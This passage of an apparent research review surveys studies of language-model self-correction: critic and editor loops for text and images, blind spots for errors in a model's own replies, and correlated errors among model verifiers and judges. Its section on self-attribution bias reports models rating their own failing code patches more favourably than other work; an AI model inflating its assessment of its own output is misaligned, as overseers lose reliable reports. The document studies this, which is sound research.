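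The researchers then replaced the oracle with the model's own verdict. The models flagged 68% of their wrong answers, but also a third of their right ones. The loop spoiled 10.9% of the initially right answers and fixed 6.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would raise accuracy only for a model that starts below about 36%. Revising only the answers that the model rejected nine times out of nine didn't solve the problem, as the loop still spoiled 6.0% of the right answers and fixed 3.5% of the wrong ones.

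Two ways a run could end were useful warning signs. In runs that ended with the model rejecting its answer but unable to name a faulty step, 51% of the initially right answers had become wrong. In runs that used up all their rounds, the figure was 77%. Samanta and colleagues therefore made the loop return to the first answer in both cases, which turned the net loss into a net gain. With this safeguard, Thought-ICS beat Self-Refine on seven of the eight models.

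These models struggled mainly with deciding whether there was an error at all. Once they knew there was one, they could often locate it.

### Separating the critic from the editor in images

In image correction, the critic and the editor are usually different models, which makes their failures easier to separate. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) used GenEval, a test whose 553 prompts specify objects, numbers, colours and positions. An object detector checks whether each picture matches its prompt and records the reason if it doesn't. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt, or 2,212 for each image generator.

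A program turned the recorded reasons into oracle instructions. If the detector found two handbags where the prompt specified four, the instruction was to add two handbags so that there were exactly four. The ordinary critic was Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that received the picture and the prompt but not the detector's result. It could keep the picture, request one edit, or defer the picture for review, which left it unchanged. The editor was VAREdit-8B throughout.

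The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old generator whose pictures failed the test in 1,324 of 2,212 cases. The score is the average accuracy across six types of request.

| Source of the instructions | Score (%) | Pictures repaired | Pictures spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | 42.2 | – | – |
| One generic instruction | 49.9 | 246 | 63 |
| Ordinary critic | 50.9 | 226 | 23 |
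| Trained critic | 59.4 | 420 | 18 |
| Oracle | 64.3 | 512 | 0 |

The oracle never edits a picture that has already passed, so it spoiled none of them. The researchers call the oracle's 13.4-point lead over the ordinary critic the instruction gap.

The ordinary critic identified the right kind of error and the right object in 39% of the failed pictures. It deferred 35%, passed 12% as correct, and misdiagnosed the other 13%. If a deferral counts as noticing that something may be wrong, the critic noticed a problem in 88% of the failures but described it correctly in fewer than half of those. When the detector found too few objects, the critic asked the editor to remove objects 84 times and to add them only 33 times, although the detector may have undercounted in some of these cases.

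The generic instruction, which needed no critic, consisted of the original prompt and a request to make the picture match it or leave the picture alone if it was already correct. It repaired slightly more pictures than the ordinary critic did but spoiled nearly three times as many, and the overall difference between them could be due to chance. The ordinary critic was therefore useful mainly because it left good pictures alone. Its diagnoses gave the editor little help beyond the prompt itself.

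### Training the critic on the oracle's diagnoses

The program that writes the oracle's diagnoses can also label training data. Agarwal and colleagues used it to label another 1,530 pictures, generated from separate prompts, and trained the same Qwen model to list every edit a picture needed. The model listed exactly the right edits for 33% of the failed test pictures before training and 71% after. The trained model's instructions closed 63% of the gap between the ordinary critic and the oracle.

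A critic could get part of that 71% without looking at the picture, because GenEval's prompts follow fixed patterns. A rule that always named the most common edit for each type of request would have been exactly right on 49% of the failures, though it would also edit every correct picture. The trained critic did much better than this rule on position, where the error depends on what is in the picture (84% against 44%), and slightly worse on counting (73% against 76%).

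The critic also worked on pictures it had not trained on. It closed the same 63% of the gap when the objects were absent from its training prompts, but only 27% when the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a much stronger generator.

### What the image editor could not fix

Even with oracle instructions, 812 of the 1,324 failures (61%) remained. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the ordinary critic raised the score from 72.0% to 74.1% and the oracle raised it to 81.2%, but 435 of the 644 failures (68%) remained even with the oracle. With either generator, the oracle left only about a quarter fewer failures than the ordinary critic.

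The type of request made a large difference. The next table shows the percentage accuracy on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures. The last column shows the percentage of the original failures that the oracle's instructions didn't repair.

| Request | Original | Ordinary critic | Trained critic | Oracle | Failures left by the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.9 | 96.6 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 15 |
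| Colour of one object | 73.7 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 32 |
| Two objects | 34.3 | 58.1 | 69.7 | 76.5 | 36 |
| Colours of two objects | 7.8 | 18.3 | 31.5 | 37.0 | 68 |
| Relative position | 4.5 | 10.8 | 29.8 | 32.5 | 71 |
| Number of objects | 37.2 | 40.0 | 43.8 | 49.1 | 81 |

Of the unrepaired pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56% still lacked an object that the editor should have added. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the most common problem was an object still in the wrong place, in 49% of the unrepaired pictures. A second editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, left almost the same share of Stable Diffusion 1.5 failures unrepaired, so the problem isn't specific to VAREdit.

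Editing a picture with perfect (oracle) instructions fixed counting errors no more often than generating a new picture from the same prompt. In a sample of 58 pictures with the wrong number of objects, editing fixed 13 and regenerating fixed 15. Across all types of request in the sample, however, editing fixed 37% of failures and regenerating fixed 16%.

The 61% is only an estimate of the editor's share. It may be too high, because the oracle's instruction is one valid edit among several, and a different one may suit the editor better. Of the 226 pictures that the ordinary critic repaired, 56 remained faulty under the oracle's instructions. The estimate may also be too low, possibly by a larger amount, because the same detector supplied the diagnoses and judged the results. When a person inspected 40 of the oracle's supposed repairs, only 70% had actually been fixed. At that rate, about 73%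 of the failures would remain unrepaired.

The benefit of training also looks smaller after the human check. The inspector confirmed 80% of the ordinary critic's repairs and 60% of the trained critic's, which would cut the trained critic's lead from 9.0% of all pictures to 3.4%. The samples were small, and only one person inspected them. A separate set of automatic judges ranked the critics in the same order as GenEval did. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the inspector confirmed 58 of 60 repairs.

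### Correct feedback on text

An image editor may fail because drawing is difficult, but models that edit text can also fail to use correct feedback, even when the required change is simple. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on three kinds of writing task that a program can check completely, with 480 tasks of each kind. The first kind required an exact number of words and the inclusion of certain phrases. The second required particular words in particular places. The third required a set number of sentences that avoided certain words or stayed within length limits. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, including how many words to add or delete, and the models could revise up to eight times.

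Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average of 55.5% across all 19 models. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 92.8%. Even GPT-5.6 Sol needed several rounds to reach an exact length. It met the requirements in 5% of its first drafts, 32% after one revision, 63% after two and 96% after four. Stopping after one revision would have understated its editing ability.

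Differences in the first drafts don't explain the range. Given the same drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B revised 84.6% successfully, while Qwen3 14B itself succeeded on 15.8%. Some models barely changed the length when asked. For requests ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero.

Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. In one experiment, the researchers removed the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation once two models had begun to repeat themselves. The models' chances of producing something new rose by 42 and 49 percentage points, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points.

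These tasks measure compliance with simple rules, and a model that can hit a word count may still fail to repair an argument. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested feedback on reasoning and knowledge questions. A second model wrote the feedback using the right answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from its comments. After up to ten rounds, all the models, including Claude 3.7, levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the correct feedback. On competition mathematics, even the best were 15 to 25 points short.

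The researchers attributed 63% to 100% of the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong, with and without extended reasoning, to failure to use clear and correct feedback, depending on the test. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning they were wrong. The cause of these failures is still unknown. Neither the models' confidence in their first answers nor their familiarity with the subject predicted them. These models are from 2025, and the near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the writing tasks suggest that newer ones follow feedback more closely, at least when it states the exact change to make.

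### Right verdict, wrong repair

A critic can also be right that something is broken but wrong about the cause. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a loop that writes interactive web pages. The critic reads the requirements and the page's code, marks each requirement as met or unmet, and suggests fixes. The editor then rewrites the page, and an automated browser tests whether it works.

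The researchers traced individual failures through the loop:

- **Wrong verdict.** The critic reported that selecting a message didn't work, although it did. The editor made a harmless change.
- **Right verdict, wrong cause.** A page of search results lacked a count for each category. The critic marked the requirement as unmet but blamed an unrelated fault. The editor fixed that fault, and the counts were still missing.
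- **Right verdict, incomplete advice.** The critic spotted one of two faults behind a broken checkbox. The editor fixed it, and the checkbox still failed.
- **Correct advice, not carried out.** Two critiques recommended the same missing piece of code. One revision added it and worked. Another left it out and failed.
- **Correct diagnosis, new error.** While adding a sign that the user had liked a topic, the editor confused the user's own like with the total number of likes, and broke the total.

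These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each failure is, but one pair does show why finding the cause matters. Two critiques of the same petition page gave identical verdicts on every requirement, and both correctly marked signing as broken. Only one explained that opening the signing window wrongly disabled the signature button. The editor carried out the suggestions from both critiques, but only the revision based on that explanation worked.

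Meng and colleagues therefore rewarded their critic for both diagnosis (D) and helpfulness (H) during training. D is the share of broken requirements the critic flags, plus the share of working requirements it passes, minus 1, so a critic that rejects everything scores 0. H is the average test score of the pages revised with its advice, minus the score of the draft. After revision, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with D alone scored 40.5 on WebRise and 33.2 on WebGen-Bench, two tests of web pages. With H alone, it scored 38.0 and 34.6. Training on D first and then on both gave the best results, 41.5 and 38.9.

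A critic with a high D may still give poor advice. H depends on the editor as much as on the critic, so good advice doesn't raise H if the editor ignores it.

### How the limits differ by task

In reasoning problems without an outside check, detection is the first obstacle. The models that Samanta and colleagues tested could often locate and correct a mistake after an oracle had rejected the answer, but the same loop did harm when it relied on the models' own verdicts. Repair is still unreliable, as the results on PaLM 2's puzzles and on competition mathematics show, but improving it can't help much if the loop keeps trying to repair correct answers.

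When the rules for a text are explicit, a program can find the errors, so the model only has to fix them. The best recent models do this almost perfectly, but many smaller ones don't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a similar difference between a large and a small model that revised flawed responses with and without outside feedback. On naturally occurring cases, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Without feedback, the large model's failures came more from not detecting the issue (19 points) than from failing to fix it when told (11 points). Most of the small model's failures were in fixing (47 points) rather than detection (27 points).

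In images, the relative difficulty of finding and fixing an error depends on the kind of error. For the colour of a single object, replacing the trained critic with the oracle would add 7.5 points, and a perfect editor would then add another 8.5, so both are worth improving. For relative position, improving the trained critic would achieve very little, because it is already within 2.7 points of the oracle, and two-thirds of the pictures still fail with the oracle's instructions.

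The reversed arrow could belong to either group. If the diagram is an editable file, fixing the arrow means swapping two recorded endpoints, so nearly all the difficulty is in finding it. If the diagram exists only as an image, the critic has to find the arrow and the editor has to redraw it without changing the other 19.

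## Why does a model overlook mistakes in its own text?

A model may miss a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it. For example, a model that gets 7 × 8 wrong will approve the wrong product no matter who wrote it. A model may also miss a mistake that it would catch in someone else's text, because something about its own text keeps it from checking. Missing knowledge requires a better model or outside information, while a failure to check might need only a different prompt. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing who appears to have written the mistake. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should still miss the mistake after the change.

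### The same error from two authors

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places identical errors in either the model's reply or the user's message. In one example, a user asks for 1 + 1. When Tsui inserts "The answer is 3." into the model's reply and has the model continue from there, it ends its turn without comment. When the same words follow the question in the user's message, the model begins a new reply and corrects the sum.

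For each condition, Tsui measured accuracy as the share of cases in which the model reached the right answer despite the error. The blind-spot rate compares the two:

Blind-spot rate = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages and 20% of those in its own replies has a rate of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A rate of zero means the model corrects errors equally often, whoever appears to have written them. The rate describes a narrower problem than a class of errors that a critic never flags, because the model can correct the same errors when they appear in user messages.

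The benchmark has three sets of errors: 286 wrong answers to trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error, and 448 mathematics solutions in which language models made their own errors. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind-spot rate averaged 64.5%. Tsui also tested two closed models, though few let a researcher write the start of their replies. All figures in the table are percentages.

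| Model | Type of error | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in model's reply | Blind-spot rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial | 82.2 | 69.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inserted in school mathematics | 88.4 | 32.8 | 62.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Genuine model errors | 38.2 | 8.0 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 99.7 | 42.7 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Inserted in school mathematics | 97.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
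| Claude Sonnet 4 | Genuine model errors | 87.7 | 57.6 | 34.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected almost every trivial error in a user's message but fewer than half of those in its own reply, so lack of knowledge can't explain the errors it missed. However, the rate is a ratio, so it can look large even when a model rarely corrects errors in either condition. Haiku's highest rate, 78.9%, reflects a gap of 30 percentage points between the two conditions, while its 62.9% rate reflects a gap of 56 points.

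The two conditions differ in more than authorship, because a model is expected to answer a user's message but can stop once its own reply looks complete. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the author's role from that of position in the conversation. The 64.5% figure measures how much less often models correct an error unprompted when it is in their own reply than when it is in a user's message. It doesn't estimate how many errors a critic in a self-correction loop misses, because that critic always gets a new turn and a request to look for errors.

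### What adding "Wait" does

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. This cut the blind-spot rate by 89.3% on average, without any training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, about the same as with its reasoning mode on (84.3%). "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

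Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Developers train ordinary chat models mostly on polished example responses, and the median response in the sets Tsui examined contained no correction words. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the model's blind-spot rate fell by 76%. The test questions were mostly about mathematics, but more than 98% of the training examples were not, so the model seems to have learned a habit of checking rather than more mathematics. Reasoning models, which already have this habit, had small or negative blind-spot rates.

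The ability was therefore present but unused. But "Wait" also hints at a mistake, and every case in this test contained one, so the accuracies don't show how often it would make a model abandon a correct answer. Other prompts that suggest a mistake do have this effect. When Yang and colleagues urged Llama3-8B to look for errors, it kept fewer of its correct answers.

### Inserted errors and a model's own

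When a model makes a mistake, the misunderstanding behind it may also affect the model's check. An error that someone else inserts into the text should be easier to catch, because it doesn't come from the model's own misunderstanding. For example, most models would never write that 1 + 1 is 3, so they should be more likely to notice that error if someone inserted it.

Tsui examined this by collecting errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. When the same text came from the user, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, so they could have caught those mistakes. The other errors may reflect missing knowledge, or an ability that needs a different trigger, so Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound. Even so, the models still missed about nine in ten natural errors when the text came from the user, although the same change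 had helped them correct many inserted errors. Some of the problems were at olympiad level, but without the hardest sets the recovery rate was still only 10.5% to 12.5%.

### Moving one claim out of the model's reasoning

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested a setup closer to a self-correction loop. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept only the problems on which the model continued without correcting it. They then explicitly asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the comparison conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word outside the reasoning, as a user message, calculator output, or a system note labelled "memory". A second model judged whether each response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

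The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Relabelling significantly increased the share of false claims the model named in ten combinations, or nine after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 points. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B named none of the false claims in the plain audit and 87% when the claim also appeared as a memory. GPT-4o's rate rose from 40% to 90% when the claim appeared as a user message.

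Models that already flagged most errors gained little. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B started at 77% and showed no significant gain. DeepSeek-R1 named every false claim in every condition, but each condition had only 10 to 13 trials. Qwen3-30B, which also reasons before answering, still rose from 53% to 83% with the memory label, so reasoning training doesn't always close the gap.

Two follow-up tests complicate the idea that the role label is what matters. Both used Qwen2.5-72B, which named 17% of the false claims in the plain audit:

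- A second copy of the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate only to 23%, compared with 70% for the memory note. Drawing attention to the claim is therefore not enough.
- When the system note had a nonsense label instead of "memory", the rate was 30%. Plain square brackets around the claim, with no role label, did about as well (33%). The word "memory" thus accounted for much of the effect.

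More importantly, the final answers did not change significantly. In the plain audit, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B already reached the right answer on 77% and 70% of the arithmetic problems, although they named few or none of the false claims, because they had recalculated without flagging the errors. This is harmless if a user needs only the final number, but in a proof or a set of instructions the false line is itself the defect, and an editor can't remove it if the critic never mentions it.

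Chen and colleagues present the method as a way to diagnose the problem. It isn't a practical fix, because someone must already know which claim to copy.

### When the critic really is the author

Most of the evidence so far comes from errors that researchers inserted. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge work the models had produced themselves. In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct. The researchers then ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one.

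This figure was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when the request for a rating followed the patch in the same conversation, and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which made them less useful for telling the two apart. Again, a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop, since GPT-5 separated the same patches almost perfectly in a new conversation.

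When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, the figure stayed at 0.99. In a related test, telling a model that it had written some code also made little difference. The bias appeared mainly when the model had actually written the work and the conversation showed it. Tsui, by contrast, found that models overlooked even errors they had not made when those errors appeared in their own replies. The results may differ because Tsui's models had to interrupt themselves unprompted, while these models were asked for a judgement. Khullar and colleagues found the bias in all ten models they tested, but not on every task, and giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not reliably reduce it.

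Starting a new conversation is easy, but it may not help the model catch many more errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. When the model reviewed them in a new session, it scored an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for one review in the original session, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the new session, although these two reviews also differed in language.

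The study is small, and its records are incomplete. Song excluded one of the three single-review runs because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Including that run would have made the new session's advantage statistically significant. With or without it, the new-session reviews found only 27% of the planted errors, according to the program that matched findings to errors. A model that reviews its own text without the conversation's history still has the same gaps in knowledge and skill, and a different model may share some of them.

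### Recovering in the middle of a solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a similar experiment. They let each model write the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written it, without being asked to check it. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

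| Model | School mathematics, unaltered | School mathematics, altered | Competition mathematics, unaltered | Competition mathematics, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
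| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

R1 recovered almost completely, and the larger ordinary models recovered often enough to show they can correct themselves without prompting. In one solution, Llama 3.3 continued from an altered overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then corrected it to the 1.2 given in the problem and recalculated. The three smallest models mostly failed to recover.

These numbers are closer to Tsui's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Llama 3.3 solved fewer than half as many school problems after the alteration as before, and its blind-spot rate in Tsui's school mathematics test was 69%. Both studies found that ordinary models have some ability to correct errors and that reasoning models have much more. Silver and colleagues also acknowledge that the errors in their study may be unusually easy to spot, because another model introduced them and they are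 simple slips, such as a changed arithmetic operation, rather than flaws in the overall approach.

A model isn't always worse at recovering from mistakes in its own text. QwQ, a reasoning model, recovered on 66% of the school problems when it had written the opening itself, but on only 24% when another model had. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's habit of checking depends on its usual style of writing.

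### Silent correction in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long working section before their final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of this section. In one example, the model carried the error through its working to a conclusion of $20, but then gave the correct final answer of $18.

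On school problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs) reached a correct final answer after incorrect working in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the error within the working in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the working in 43% of cases, and reached a correct final answer without doing so in another 20%.

The researchers looked for the source of this behaviour in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations during correct answers that followed corrupted working and during correct answers that followed sound working, and called the difference between the two averages a critique vector. Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's activations as it worked raised its accuracy after an inserted error from 77% to almost 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just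 above 50%. Adding the vector also improved the models' detection of errors in other solutions by about 5 points, but it sometimes made them reject correct solutions.

The mechanism is therefore real enough to manipulate, but it did little to correct the models' natural errors. When no errors were inserted, the models reached the right answer despite wrong working in at most 1.9% of all problems. That is 0 to 11% of the problems with wrong working, about as low as Tsui's recovery rate for natural errors. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models hardly use their critical ability on natural errors. Another possible explanation is that the models solve the problem again when they write the answer, and that this helps only when the original error was not their own.

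*The Validation Gap* (2025) suggests one reason a model may miss a wrong calculation. In the small models it examines, some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, mainly check whether the numbers in a solution match each other. If a solution states that 7 + 8 = 16 and then concludes that Jane has 16 apples, the two numbers match, so this check misses the error. It would more easily detect a slip in copying the result, but a model that has made an arithmetic mistake usually carries the wrong result forward.

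### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain why producing a wrong word would make it harder for a model to notice. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the internal state that produces the next one. Petrova and Vejsiu treat an error as a small disturbance to that state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model keeps writing.

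They combine the effects of all the steps into one mathematical object and compute its spectral radius, ρ, roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows on each pass through the whole sequence. If ρ is 1 or more, the disturbance persists, later predictions adapt to the error, and the wrong continuation eventually looks as likely as the right one. If ρ is below 1, the disturbance fades, and the model can supposedly recognise the error as a deviation. They report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with blind-spot rates above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with rates below 10%.

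It is plausible that later text tends to fit earlier text, but the theory doesn't establish that this causes the blind spot:

- Tsui's models did not generate the errors. In both conditions they received the same words as fixed text, so an effect of generating a token can't explain the difference.
- A disturbance that fades leaves less trace in the later states. That could make an error harder to notice, not easier.
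- The theory requires a correction word such as "Wait" to shift the state by more than (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ). For a model with ρ = 1.31, this threshold is negative, so any word at all would work. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is meaningless when ρ is 1 or more, which is exactly when the theory predicts a blind spot. They illustrate the effect of "Wait" with ρ = 0.95, where there should be no blind spot to remove.
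- The reported data are inconsistent. One table gives an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% for the four text models before any correction, the same figure that Tsui found for 14 models. The individual rates in another table average about 36%.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

If a model's natural errors are hard for it to catch, the best models' errors might be the hardest. Li found a pattern of this kind and called it the accuracy-correction paradox. On 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, DeepSeek was right 94% of the time but corrected only 17% of its errors when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 27% of its errors, while Claude 3 Haiku was right 70% of the time and corrected 29%.

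The evidence is thin because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five of them. Three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate, 6% to 35%, includes both other models' rates. The order also reversed when Li told each model which step it had identified as faulty. DeepSeek's correction rate rose to 27%, while those of GPT-3.5 and Claude fell to 16% and 13%.

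Li gives the same explanation as for repeated reflection, that most of a strong model's errors are deeper than arithmetic slips. This could produce the paradox even if every model were equally good at correcting any given error. If each model corrected 40% of its arithmetic slips and 10% of its other errors, GPT-3.5 would correct about 29% of its errors overall and DeepSeek about 17%, because slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. These rates are close to what Li observed.

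Claude doesn't fit this pattern. Only 37% of its errors were slips, which would predict a correction rate of about 21%, yet its rate was the highest of the three. The categories are also uncertain because each model classified its own errors, and a model that misinterpreted a problem may not detect that it did. Some of DeepSeek's 30 errors could be mistakes in the answer key, which the model could not fix by checking its work.

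For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment in which all seven models continued from the same altered openings, and so faced the same errors. On school mathematics, R1 recovered on 87% of the problems, Llama 3.3 70B on 46% and the smallest model on 9%. The stronger models were generally much better at correcting these errors. If the paradox holds up in larger samples, the likely reason is that strong models leave behind harder errors, not that they are worse at correction.

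## Does adding a second model or more checks help?

Several checks are much better than one if their mistakes are independent. In the earlier example of 100 flow diagrams, the verifier accepted 8 of the 20 faulty ones, a false acceptance rate of 40%. If each diagram must also pass a second verifier with the same rate, and the two make unrelated mistakes, the second accepts 40% of those 8, or about 3. A third verifier would leave about 1. But if all three misread the same arrows, all 8 still pass.

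The chance that two verifiers both accept a wrong output is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

The last factor, the chance that the second verifier accepts an error the first one missed, equals the second verifier's overall false acceptance rate only if their mistakes are independent. If the two tend to miss the same errors, the chance is higher and can reach 1. A verifier with a good overall record may therefore add little if it does badly on the errors the first one missed.

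### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared multiple-choice answers from models on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face (349 models) and Helm (71 models). For each pair of models, they counted how many of the questions that both got wrong had the same wrong answer from both. They left out the other questions because two accurate models agree on most of them by being right.

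On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. The random rate is easy to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would look like an error that many good models share. But a tempting option is a problem for a self-correction loop too, since the critic may find it as convincing as the generator did.

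After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed on more of their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm, where the fitted equation gives about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if each model's accuracy is one standard deviation above average.

Shared errors also limit voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

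Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better, a task closer to a critic's. They converted the correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three therefore count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

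Frontier judges from different companies had about as many errors in common as three Gemini models did. The errors of frontier models and small open models were much less correlated, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies scored 93.3% on their own, so it isn't worth adding independent judges if they are too inaccurate.

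Models can all agree and still be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time. With the same individual error rates but independent errors, it would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

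Correlations between pairs of models don't show how often all of them fail at once. If three models each fail on half of all problems, and any two fail together on a quarter, as independent models would, all three could still fail together on a quarter of the problems or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method that picks one of their answers could score above 94.8%. A verifier might still reject all 67 wrong answers on those problems, but it would have no right answer to choose instead.

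### Does it matter who checks whom?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as both generators and verifiers on nine kinds of task. They compared models checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Their measure, verifier gain, predicts how much accuracy would improve if the generator kept producing new answers until the verifier accepted one. It is the generation-verification gap for a verifier that only accepts or rejects each answer.

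Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. In 108 pairings across families, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own.

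Training models to reason made them better at solving problems but reduced what they gained from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in 1% to 2% by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. So when a finished Qwen3 answer contains an error, the model has often already checked its work once and missed it.

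The advantage of checking another family's work may be partly an effect of averaging. When a strong model checks itself, it sees only a strong model's errors. Its average score on other families includes much weaker models, whose errors are easier to catch and whose answers have more room for improvement. *Verification Mirage* (2026) made a fairer comparison on questions about medical images by having every verifier judge the same wrong answers from six models, in a new conversation and without knowing which model wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each generator's errors were to accept, the study still found that verifiers were more likely to accept wrong answers they had produced themselves.

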